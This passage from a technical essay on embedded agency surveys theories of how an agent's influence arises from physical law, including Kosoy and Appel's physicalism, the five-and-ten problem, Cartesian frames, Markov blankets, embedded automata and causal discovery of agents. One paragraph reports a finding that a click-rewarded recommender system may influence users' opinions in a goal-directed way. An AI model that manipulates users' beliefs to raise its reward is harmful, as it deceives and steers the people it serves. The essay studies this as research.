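2. Most ways of assigning outputs to these programs are absurd, since the same digit could come out as both 3 and 7. Keep only the assignments that are consistent enough, for example those that give each digit exactly one value.
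3. Let each remaining assignment determine probabilities for physical states, such as the momentum of a field at a point.
4. Combine this with beliefs about which assignments are correct. The result is a physicalist hypothesis $\Theta$, and so far nobody has mentioned an agent.
5. Take the source code $G$ of an agent. For each policy $\pi$, keep the part of $\Theta$ in which $G$ behaves as $\pi$ requires, and call it $\Theta_\pi$.

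If $G$ has any influence on this universe, $\Theta_\pi$ will vary with $\pi$. The post proposes measuring the influence by the diameter of the whole collection, meaning the greatest distance between any two members:

$$\text{influence of } G = \max_{\pi,\sigma}\; d(\Theta_\pi, \Theta_\sigma)$$

It leaves the distance $d$ open, and for the lamp we can use total variation distance. Suppose the lamp starts off, and a bad wire delivers the agent's command one time in ten and otherwise does nothing. After one step, the lamp is on with probability 0.1 under "always on" and 0 under "always off." No two policies differ by more than this, so the influence is 0.1. It would be 1 with a perfect wire and 0 with no wire.

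The choice of distance $d$ could change the answer a great deal. A computer in a sealed box might have a large influence if $d$ counts every atom inside the box, but almost none if $d$ counts only what someone outside could notice. Counting every atom seems right for deciding whether a universe runs $G$ at all, but not for deciding how much $G$ can achieve.

### How to tell a contrived origin from a natural one

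A large diameter doesn't guarantee a believable story. In version A, the influence is as large as possible because someone wrote it into the law. So the post also measures how contrived the connection is, using the complexity of the agent's source code relative to the physical hypothesis. Surprisingly, a higher relative complexity means a less contrived theory of origin.

Suppose $G$ is 100,000 bits long. If the law of physics reads "the lamp obeys the following program" and then lists $G$, anyone who has the law can specify $G$ in perhaps 20 bits by pointing to the list. The low figure is a sign that someone has put the agent into the law. If the law instead describes fields and contains no trace of $G$, specifying $G$ still takes many bits, even for someone who has the law.

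However, a universe that actually produces the agent also provides a shortcut to its code: run the laws forward, go to the right place and time, and read the program off the hardware. Specifying the place and time takes about 220 bits, by the earlier estimate for a bridge rule, and the instructions for reading the hardware might take a few thousand more. So a natural origin could have a relative complexity of only a few thousand bits, which is well above 20 but far below 100,000. For a short program, the natural and contrived cases might be hard to tell apart.

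Chance in the laws would help, because if the laws don't determine which machines get built, the shortcut also has to specify how the chance events turned out. A limit on computing time would also help, because simulating the history of a universe takes vastly longer than copying a list.

An ordinary simplicity prior already penalizes contrived origins to some extent. A law that contains all of $G$ is about 100,000 bits longer than one that doesn't, so it starts with about $2^{-100{,}000}$ times the weight. But this penalty would disappear if we measured description length relative to the agent's own source code, as Kosoy and Appel once suggested. Laws of physics could then refer to the agent with almost no extra bits, so hypotheses in which the agent controls the stars would have short descriptions. These hypotheses would also strongly affect its decisions, because they are the ones in which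 its policy makes the most difference. We would then need a separate penalty for contrived origins.

So far, this is only a plan. The post says that a theory of origin "has not been formalized yet", and it specifies neither the distance nor the measure of complexity. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* doesn't formalize it either. Its list of next steps includes a set of axioms that would single out one bridge transform, but not a theory of origin. Ogren also claims that physicalist agents handle embedded agency by default, since an agent's hardware is just another part of the universe to learn about. The framework allows hypotheses about the agent's hardware, but someone still has to write one in which the hardware plays the role that $U_\pi$ plays in the toy model.

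### Influence without a channel

Kosoy and Appel's original work contains a partial step in this direction, in its discussion of agents whose goals depend on things they can't observe. Such an agent needs a program $T$ that computes how the world changes. In the main version, $T$ takes the present state, the agent's action and an input from "nature", which covers whatever the other inputs leave undetermined. An alternative version omits the agent's action, so $T$ takes only the state and nature's input.

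The agent can still have influence, because it is uncertain about the outputs of both $T$ and its own program $G$, and the two may be connected. Suppose the state $s$ describes, particle by particle, a room with a working computer that is running $G$ and is wired to the lamp. The agent can't calculate $T(s)$, because that would mean simulating the whole room. But it may believe the following:

| | $T(s)$ has the lamp on | $T(s)$ has the lamp off |
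|---|---|---|
| **$G$ outputs "on"** | Possible | Ruled out |
| **$G$ outputs "off"** | Ruled out | Possible |

When the agent considers the policy "on", only the top row remains, and in that row the universe runs the computations that make up a history in which the lamp is lit. When it considers "off", the universe runs different computations. Neither program takes the other's output as an input, and a physicist who had never heard of the agent would see the same rule for how the world changes.

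This is much closer to version B than to version A. It also lets us check whether a claim about the agent's influence is correct, which version A doesn't. If $s$ contains a computer running $G$, we could in principle prove that $T(s)$ has the lamp on exactly when $G$ outputs "on". If the wire has come loose in $s$, the proof fails.

However, the definition doesn't explain how the agent comes to believe the table. It moves the assumption from the laws of physics into the agent's beliefs about mathematics. A theory of origin would have to show that an agent with reasonable beliefs about computers, wires and factories would end up with this table rather than another.

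### The five-and-ten problem

Getting the table wrong can be disastrous, and more knowledge doesn't necessarily help. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a program that has to take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and that knows its own source code. In a simplified version, the program looks for a proof of this sentence, which we can call $S$:

*If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.*

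The program takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. This seems harmless, because the $10 bill is worth $10 and $S$ looks false.

But suppose $S$ has a proof. The program will find it, take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

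The program's own logic can reproduce that argument. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$. So a proof of $S$ exists, the program finds it, and the program takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no error, but it judged an option by statements that are true only because it doesn't take that option.

Toy models with policy-dependent dynamics leave out the hard problem of working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The modeller writes one evolution for the policy that takes the $5 and another for the policy that takes the $10, so anyone can compare the two before the agent starts to think. A law that doesn't include the agent's policy doesn't provide this comparison.

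In version B, suppose the lamp has been on for three steps and $w$ is 0. What would happen if the agent flipped the lamp now? If the law has no exceptions, $w$ would have to be 1 now and so would always have been 1. The lamp would then have been flashing, so the past would have been different. If we hold the past fixed instead, $w$ has to jump from 0 to 1, which violates the law. Philosophers have defended both ways of answering such questions, and the law doesn't determine which to use.

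A physicalist agent avoids the simplest form of the five-and-ten problem because it has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. No hypothesis rules out taking the $10, so no statement about the $10 becomes true merely because the agent declines it. But the agent still needs beliefs about what the world would be like if it took the $10, and if it never does, nothing it sees will correct them. Suppose its table connects "$G$ takes the $10" with getting nothing. The agent takes the $5, gets $5 as expected, and continues to believe the table.

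Preferring simple hypotheses is some defense, because a hypothesis in which hands hold whatever they grasp is shorter than one that makes an exception for $G$ and $10 bills. But this helps only if the agent derives its table from general beliefs about hands and bills, and a theory of origin was supposed to provide that derivation. The five-and-ten problem is therefore a good test for any proposed theory of origin, though not in a toy model with $U_\pi$ written in, where every agent passes.

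### An observer with no special laws

A different toy theory from physics derives something about an agent, a limit on what it can know as an observer, instead of postulating it. In quantum mechanics, nobody can know a particle's exact position and exact momentum at once. The physicist Robert Spekkens reproduced many quantum phenomena in an essentially classical theory by assuming that observers can never know more than half of what there is to know about a system. *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2025) obtains the same limit without assuming it.

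In the "nomic toy theory", every system is like a set of classical particles with exact positions and momenta, and the laws are deterministic. An observer is the same kind of system as anything it observes, except that half of its variables are "manifest", meaning that they make up the data directly available to it. A simple example is a measuring device with a needle whose position is manifest but whose momentum isn't.

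Suppose the needle has position $Q$ and momentum $P$, and the object has position $q$ and momentum $p$. The laws allow this interaction:

$$Q' = Q + q \qquad P' = P \qquad q' = q \qquad p' = p - P$$

The needle moves by exactly $q$, so an observer that knows where the needle started learns the object's position. But the interaction also changes the object's momentum by $P$. This change has a definite value, but the observer can't see it and so can't correct for it.

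A second needle cannot accurately record the momentum at the same time. The reason involves the *Poisson bracket*, a quantity from classical mechanics that is 1 for a position and its own momentum, and 0 for variables of two separate systems. Every interaction that the laws allow leaves brackets unchanged. The positions of the two needles have a bracket of 0 before the measurement, so they must have a bracket of 0 afterward. If the needles ended at $Q_1 + q$ and $Q_2 + p$, their bracket would be 1, so no allowed interaction can do this. An interaction can leave them at $Q_1 + q$ and $Q_2 + p - P_1$, but then the first needle's hidden momentum $P_1$ makes the second reading inaccurate.

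The main result of Fankhauser and colleagues is a general theorem that an observer can learn several quantities at once only if the Poisson bracket of every pair is 0. Spekkens assumed exactly this restriction. No observer inside the universe could ever obtain a list of every position and momentum, although a being outside it could.

In the quantum model with the tape, the designer picks the measurement that the agent makes at every step and defines $U_\pi$ so that the tape records the result. In the nomic theory, by contrast, the laws determine which measurements are possible for a system made of the same stuff as everything else. Which policies physics permits depends partly on which measurements it permits. Someone could try to do the same for actions by asking which policies a system of a given size could carry out under a given law, as Version B does for a controller with one bit.

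Fankhauser and colleagues still choose which variables are manifest, just as we chose to call $w$ the controller. They require very little of an observer, not even goals or a policy, and their theory doesn't explain how observers come to exist. Because they still mark the observer in advance, they don't remove the agent-environment split completely. But marking the observer assumes much less than postulating $U_\pi$, since it gives the observer no powers that the laws don't already give to every system.

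### When the postulate is worth making

Without a theory of origin, policy-dependent dynamics are often the only way to get an answer. The quantum post applies them to a puzzle named after the physicist Eugene Wigner. A friend of Wigner's, shut in a laboratory, measures a particle's spin and then takes action 0 or action 1. Wigner then makes a delicate measurement on the whole laboratory, including the friend.

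If the friend always takes action 0 and her measurement causes no collapse, Wigner is certain to get one particular result, which we can call "plus". If the friend believes the state collapsed when she looked, she expects Wigner to get "plus" or "minus" with equal probability. Suppose that with action 0 she loses nothing if Wigner gets "plus" and 10 if he gets "minus", and that with action 1 she loses 1 whatever he gets. If she believes in the collapse, she expects to lose 5 from action 0, so she takes action 1, even though without a collapse she would lose nothing by always taking action 0.

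The physicalist calculation recommends action 0 in a problem of this form. It depends on how the laboratory evolves under each of the friend's policies, which the post assumes. Nobody could yet derive this from a description of her brain. Assuming it made it possible to learn something, without waiting for the derivation, about whether the theory can handle a case in which two observers seem to need different laws.

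It is fairly safe to postulate the agent's influence when that influence passes through a device that someone has built and tested, and when the agent has enough memory for the policies under discussion. A physicist makes the same assumption by treating the angle of a filter as a free parameter in an equation, and gets good predictions even though the hand that turns the filter is also made of particles. The assumption becomes risky when the question is about how the agent is built, damaged or replaced, because these events change the connection that the model holds fixed.

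Policy-dependent models would still be useful after someone had worked out a theory of origin, because the theory could be checked against them. If an intact computer in a laboratory runs $G$, the theory should predict approximately the evolution that the model assumes for each policy. It should predict the same evolution for every policy if a fire has destroyed the computer.

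## Can the agent be found in the dynamics instead of assumed?

If we gave someone only the law of version B, the lamp world with a second cell $w$, and asked them to find the agent, they would have no reason to pick $w$ as the controller over $u = \text{lamp}\oplus w$.

Researchers have proposed several general methods for finding agents in a larger system. Each method requires someone to make certain decisions before using it, and the easiest way to compare the methods is by those decisions.

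### Two buttons and a lamp

Ann and Bob each have a button. A lamp lights if exactly one of them presses. This is the situation from Ann's side:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann presses** | Dark | Lit |
| **Ann doesn't press** | Lit | Dark |

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, calls a table like this a *Cartesian frame*. It consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a function that combines one of each into a possible world:

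$$C = (A, E, \cdot) \qquad\qquad \cdot : A\times E\to W$$

Garrabrant defines versions of actions, observations and time steps from the pattern of entries in a frame, which has none of them built in. An agent can *ensure* a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can *prevent* it if some row contains only worlds where the fact is false. The agent *controls* the fact if it can do both. Each row of Ann's table contains both "lit" and "dark", so she does not control the lamp.

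If Ann sees Bob's choice before making her own, she has four policies:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Always press** | Dark | Lit |
| **Never press** | Lit | Dark |
| **Copy Bob** | Dark | Dark |
| **Do the opposite** | Lit | Lit |

Now Ann controls the lamp. Garrabrant treats observation as the ability to make one's choice depend on a fact, and proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact. If Ann could observe whether the lamp ends up lit, she could copy Bob if it is lit and do the opposite if it is dark, but no possible world fits that policy.

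*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes how one agent can be part of another. If Ann and Bob act as a team, the agent has four options, the environment has one, and the team controls the lamp. Moving Bob's choice into the environment, which the paper calls *externalizing*, gives Ann's original table. *Committing* means deleting some of an agent's options, as when Ann promises never to press. The paper proves that committing and then externalizing can turn any agent into any of its subagents. These operations also give an exact way to move the faulty motor across the boundary and see which of the agent's powers change.

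The same worlds allow many frames. Suppose each world is defined by which of the two buttons, Ann's and Bob's, were pressed, so there are four worlds. We can divide them in half by Ann's button, by Bob's button, or by whether the lamp is lit. Letting the agent choose between the halves of one division and the environment between the halves of another gives six frames. Adding the team's frame and the frame of a bystander with one option makes eight frames in which each world appears exactly once. In one of them, the agent decides whether the lamp is lit and the environment decides whether Ann presses her button. Nobody in the room has that role, but the mathematics doesn't rank this frame below Ann's.

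### Why free choice stays primitive

A frame requires every pairing of an agent's option with an environment's option to produce a possible world. A deterministic law with a fixed starting state produces only one world. Once duplicate rows and columns are removed, the frame's table has a single entry, and the agent can't prevent anything that happens.

We can get a larger table by allowing several starting states, of which Version B has four. If $w$ is the agent's option and the lamp's first state is the environment's, then the lamp's next state follows Ann's first table exactly, and the agent does not control it. If $u$ is the agent's option instead, the lamp's next state is $u$, and the agent controls it completely. The law is the same in both cases, so we can't determine the agent's power from the law before choosing the frame.

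Garrabrant deliberately treats free choice as basic. The theory describes what agents could do and leaves what they actually do for later. This makes frames useful for comparing proposed divisions of the world, but they don't provide a way to search for the right one.

Frames can describe a world where the agent never exists, which the standard loop can't. Garrabrant's example adds a column for a meteor that hits the earth before the agent is born. Every row has the same entry in that column, because the agent's options make no difference there. If we add a meteor column to Ann's second table, she no longer controls the lamp, although she still does assuming no meteor comes.

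A column for a broken wire would take away Ann's control in the same way, even if the wire fails only once in a million years. Without probabilities over environments, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work, a frame can't distinguish an agent that nearly always gets its way from one that is helpless.

### Boundaries in the statistics

Markov blankets bring in the probabilities. If $I$ stands for the variables inside a boundary, $X$ for those outside and $B$ for those on the boundary itself, then $B$ is a *Markov blanket* when

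$$P(I, X\mid B) = P(I\mid B)\,P(X\mid B)$$

Once we know the boundary, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. This condition held approximately for the two distant stars, with their summaries as $B$.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988, along with a rule for finding one in a causal network. A variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If a manual switch, as well as the metal strip, can close the thermostat's electrical contact, the strip's blanket contains the room temperature, the contact and the switch. The switch is included because it affects what we can infer about the strip from the contact. If the contact is closed and the switch is off, the strip must be bent, but if the switch is on, a closed contact is no evidence either way. Once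 we know the state of all three, the weather outside gives us no more information about the strip.

We could also draw the boundary around the strip and the contact together. Their blanket contains the room temperature, the switch, the heater and anything else that acts on the heater, such as a fuse. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, the philosopher Andy Clark emphasizes that blankets nest inside larger blankets. He argues that living things have more than one such boundary, and that these boundaries can move. Which boundary to emphasize depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain.

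Clark is replying to another philosopher, Jakob Hohwy, who uses a Markov blanket to argue that the mind stops at the nerves that carry signals in and commands out. Clark cites an experiment in which Botox stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. Hohwy's boundary leaves the facial muscles outside the mind, while a larger blanket would include them. Hohwy could answer that a stiff face matters only because it changes the signals that reach the brain, as he would expect if the mind stops at those nerves. Because the result fits both boundaries, it doesn't show which is right.

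### What a blanket misses

If every variable in a network has a Markov blanket, having one can't be what makes something an agent. A partial answer comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free energy principle describes living things as systems that keep themselves within the states they need to survive. Clark quotes him as saying that the surface of a cell may form a Markov blanket, but a candle flame can't have one because gas flowing away from its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Requiring the boundary to last rules out flames but not stones.

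A more technical problem is that a physical barrier may fail the test. Suppose a wall takes a fresh random value, 0 or 1, at every step, and a cell on each side copies the wall's previous value. At any moment, the two cells hold the same value, which is unrelated to the wall's present value. Someone who already knows the wall's present value can therefore still learn the value of one cell by looking at the other. This means the wall is not a Markov blanket at that moment, even though the two sides interact only through it.

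Conditioning on the wall's whole history restores the independence. But the boundary is then a record over time, and if it moves, someone has to track which variables belonged to it at each step.

We also need a source for the probabilities. In version B, if we know the exact starting state, every variable has a definite value and any set of variables is a blanket for any other. If we instead give the four starting states equal probability, the lamp is independent of $w$ and also independent of $u$, so we can't use the statistics to pick either one as the controller.

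### A patch of a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this dependence on probabilities by using the law itself to define the boundary. Its worlds are infinite collections of cells that all follow the same local rule and together can carry out any computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is black or white and its next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors.

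The next state of a three-by-three block of cells depends on the block and the ring of 16 cells around it. The block's state two steps ahead depends on the block and the 40 nearest cells outside it. The region keeps growing with each further step because influences can travel one cell per step.

An *embedded automaton* is a set of internal cells $\Theta$ together with input cells $X$ and output cells $Y$. One function updates the internal cells and another sets the output:

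$$u : X\times\Theta\to\Theta \qquad\qquad \pi : X\times\Theta\to Y$$

(The letters here stand for the possible contents of those cells.) Suppose that, for some number of steps $k$, the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect $\Theta$. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton then behaves exactly like a policy with memory, and that the rest of the grid behaves like a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard kind of environment whose hidden state the agent detects only through its sensors.

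So the ordinary loop of actions and observations can truly describe part of a world whose law is defined without an agent. Unlike AIXI, this agent has to fit in its world, which is always larger than the agent. Its capacity is at most the size of its internal state space, so there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce. For example, an agent with three internal cells has eight internal states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps, so it can't give a signal exactly once every nine steps. Adding cells raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

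Orseau and Ring had already made an agent part of its environment's memory, and Lewandowski and colleagues add the local law that defines a boundary. They still don't say how to choose the cells, and by their definition every finite patch of the grid has a boundary, even an empty patch.

The thing we want to follow can also move out of a fixed patch. A glider is a group of five black cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 12 steps it has left the three-by-three block where it began. An agent defined as that block would now be empty, so to treat the glider as the agent, we have to let its internal cells change over time. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, point to earlier attempts to define individuals in cellular automata, the family of grid worlds that includes the Game of Life. They treat defining an individual as a separate problem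 that we may have to solve before asking whether the individual is an agent.

Lewandowski and colleagues do offer a way to rank automata, called *interactivity*. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity $K$, it is

$$K(\text{future behavior}) - K(\text{future behavior}\mid\text{past behavior})$$

The measure is high when future behavior is complex but easy to predict from the past. A glider repeats the same short cycle, so it scores low. An automaton that passes on random bits also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

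Interactivity has been proposed as a measure of the ability to keep adapting, though its proposers call that claim speculative. As a test for agency, it would give some odd results. Suppose a music box repeats a random pattern of 1,000 beats, each either a note or a silence. The next 1,000 beats take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch, but almost none given the previous 1,000. The music box's interactivity is the difference, about 1,000 bits, even though it never adapts to anything.

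### Testing whether the system would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if the effects of its actions changed. The music box is not an agent by this definition, because it would play the same tune even if a different tune had better effects. Neither is a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

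Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. An experimenter can now change the rules and let the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials:

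| | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left |
|---|---|---|
| **Original rules** | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Ice usually reverses the move** ($p = 0.25$) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Cheese usually on the left** ($q = 0.1$) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Both changes** | 0.7 | 0.3 |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left after either change and back to the right after both.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. For every variable, such as the mouse's choice or its position, they add a *mechanism variable* that represents the rule that determines it. The experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one variable at a time and records which others respond. A variable is a decision if its rule adapts to the variable's effects.

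The experimenter identifies the goal of the mouse's decision by cutting causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position matters only as a means. The mouse still responds to the cheese's location when getting the cheese has no further effects, so the algorithm marks the cheese as the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under certain assumptions. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change and always break ties the same way, and the experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relation between a variable and its causes. Different agents must also have separate goals. When a robot and a human share a goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent.

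The method can reveal influence that designers have overlooked. Suppose a system recommends articles and is rewarded for the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. An earlier analysis concluded that this system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the model is trained on past clicks, a change in how people react to the articles will change the model, and then the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the system may be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, not just as a side effect.

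### The thermostat and its factory

By this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction between a trained program whose policy is frozen and the training process that produced it.

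The cell $w$ in version B also fails the test, because it keeps its value whatever the lamp does. A factory that set $w$ according to how lamps work might pass. The test therefore takes some account of the agent's origin, which most of the other methods ignore. However, it can reveal the factory's role only if the factory is already among the variables, so it is not yet a theory of origin.

As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the choice of variables affects the answer in other ways. If the true goal is missing from the model, the algorithm labels that goal's causes as goals. One common type of learning program has two parts, one that chooses actions and another that advises the first. If the model has a variable for each part's output, the algorithm finds two agents with different goals, but it finds only one in a coarser model of the same program.

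*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a stronger criticism, that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the causal model includes mechanism variables, but finds none in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes a graded measure that doesn't need these variables, based on how well we can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a goal. This avoids a sharp line between thermostats and mice, which is probably an advantage. But it loses part of the original test's appeal, because a system can be easy to predict as a goal-seeker in familiar conditions and still fail to adapt when they change.

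Interventions also require an experimenter. A programmer can pause a simulated Game of Life and change its rule. In our universe, we can change the ice under a mouse, but nobody can change the laws of physics to see how the mouse would respond. The test therefore only covers changes that one part of the world can make to another.

### Reading a machine as an agent

Biehl and Virgo assume that we know exactly how a machine works, so they need no interventions. They ask whether we can consistently describe the machine's states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions.

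The machine has internal states $m$, inputs and outputs, and its output $\omega(m)$ depends only on its internal state. To interpret it, we choose a POMDP with hidden states, possible actions and a reward function. We also choose an *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

- When an input moves the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief $\psi(m')$ must be what Bayes' theorem gives for someone who started with $\psi(m)$ and received that input.
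- The output must be the best action for that belief, so $\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy of the POMDP.

In their worked example, based on a 1978 paper by E. J. Sondik, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1. We read it as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. Suppose the number is 0, so the machine is certain that the hidden state is 2. It gives output 1, after which the next hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Input 1 then arrives. This input has a probability of 1/5 if the hidden state is now 1 and 3/5 if it is 2, so Bayes' theorem gives

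$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2 + 0.5\times 0.6} = 0.25$$

The machine's update rule moves its state from 0 to exactly 0.25.

The beliefs have to be consistent but not necessarily correct. The same thermostat could have the true belief that it is warming a cold room or the false belief that it is cooling a hot one, as long as each model fits the thermostat's updates and outputs. Biehl and Virgo count this as an advantage over the original literature on the free energy principle. That literature derives an agent's model from its actual surroundings, so the model can't be wrong, even though real agents often are.

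Far too many systems pass this test, because any deterministic machine of this kind qualifies, even a vending machine. The hidden states can be defined as copies of the machine's internal states that change in exactly the same way as inputs arrive at random. We can then interpret the machine as always certain of the current hidden state, and set the reward to 1 whenever it gives the output that it does in fact give in that state, and 0 otherwise. Under this interpretation, its beliefs update correctly and its actions are optimal.

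Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a machine together with an interpretation, and they offer this as one example of a possible definition of agency. They could accept that every such machine has at least one interpretation. An observer could still exclude the vending machine by preferring simple explanations, which is also the remedy for silly goals in the argument about frames. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is shorter than a list of outputs for a hundred temperature readings, whereas the vending machine's artificial goal only restates its list of outputs.

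*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, interprets only a system's outward behavior. This avoids having to examine the system's internal state, but someone still has to specify which events count as its behavior.

### Is being interpretable as an agent enough?

| | What someone must supply | What the method gives | One answer or many |
|---|---|---|---|
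| **Cartesian frames** | Possible worlds and a division into choices | What each agent can ensure or prevent | Many |
| **Markov blankets** | Variables and their probabilities | Boundaries | Many, often nested |
| **Embedded automata** | A local law and a choice of cells | The standard loop, with limited capacity | Many |
| **Causal discovery** | Variables and a way to intervene on them | Decisions and goals | One for each set of variables, if the assumptions hold |
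| **Interpretation maps** | A machine with inputs and outputs | Consistent beliefs and goals | Many |

Interpretability is neither sufficient nor necessary for explaining an agent's influence. Biehl and Virgo point out that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its state changes the world. Those "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Conversely, a boulder that dams a river has a lot of influence, but describing it as an agent doesn't help explain that influence.

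A policy has influence if changing it would change the world. Kenton and colleagues define agency by the reverse dependence, in which the policy would be different if the world worked differently. Their algorithm tests for both. It finds that the mouse's choice affects its position and that the rule behind the choice adapts to the ice. The boulder has influence but does not adapt, and the same is true of a frozen program controlling a power station. It would be a mistake to ignore the program's influence because it fails the test for agency.

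The other methods could supply parts of an explanation. An embedded automaton shows that a region of a lawful world can carry out a policy, and its capacity limits which policies are available. A lasting Markov blanket would help us choose a region to test, and a frame would describe what the thing inside could guarantee. We could try these methods in sequence on a computer built inside a simulated grid world, where a programmer can copy the grid, replace the computer's program in one copy, and compare what happens next.

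That experiment would measure the program's influence even though nobody wrote that influence into the law. The result would still depend on which cells the programmer chose to replace. An agent inside the grid couldn't run the experiment on its whole world, so it would have to estimate the result from experience with other computers and other programs.
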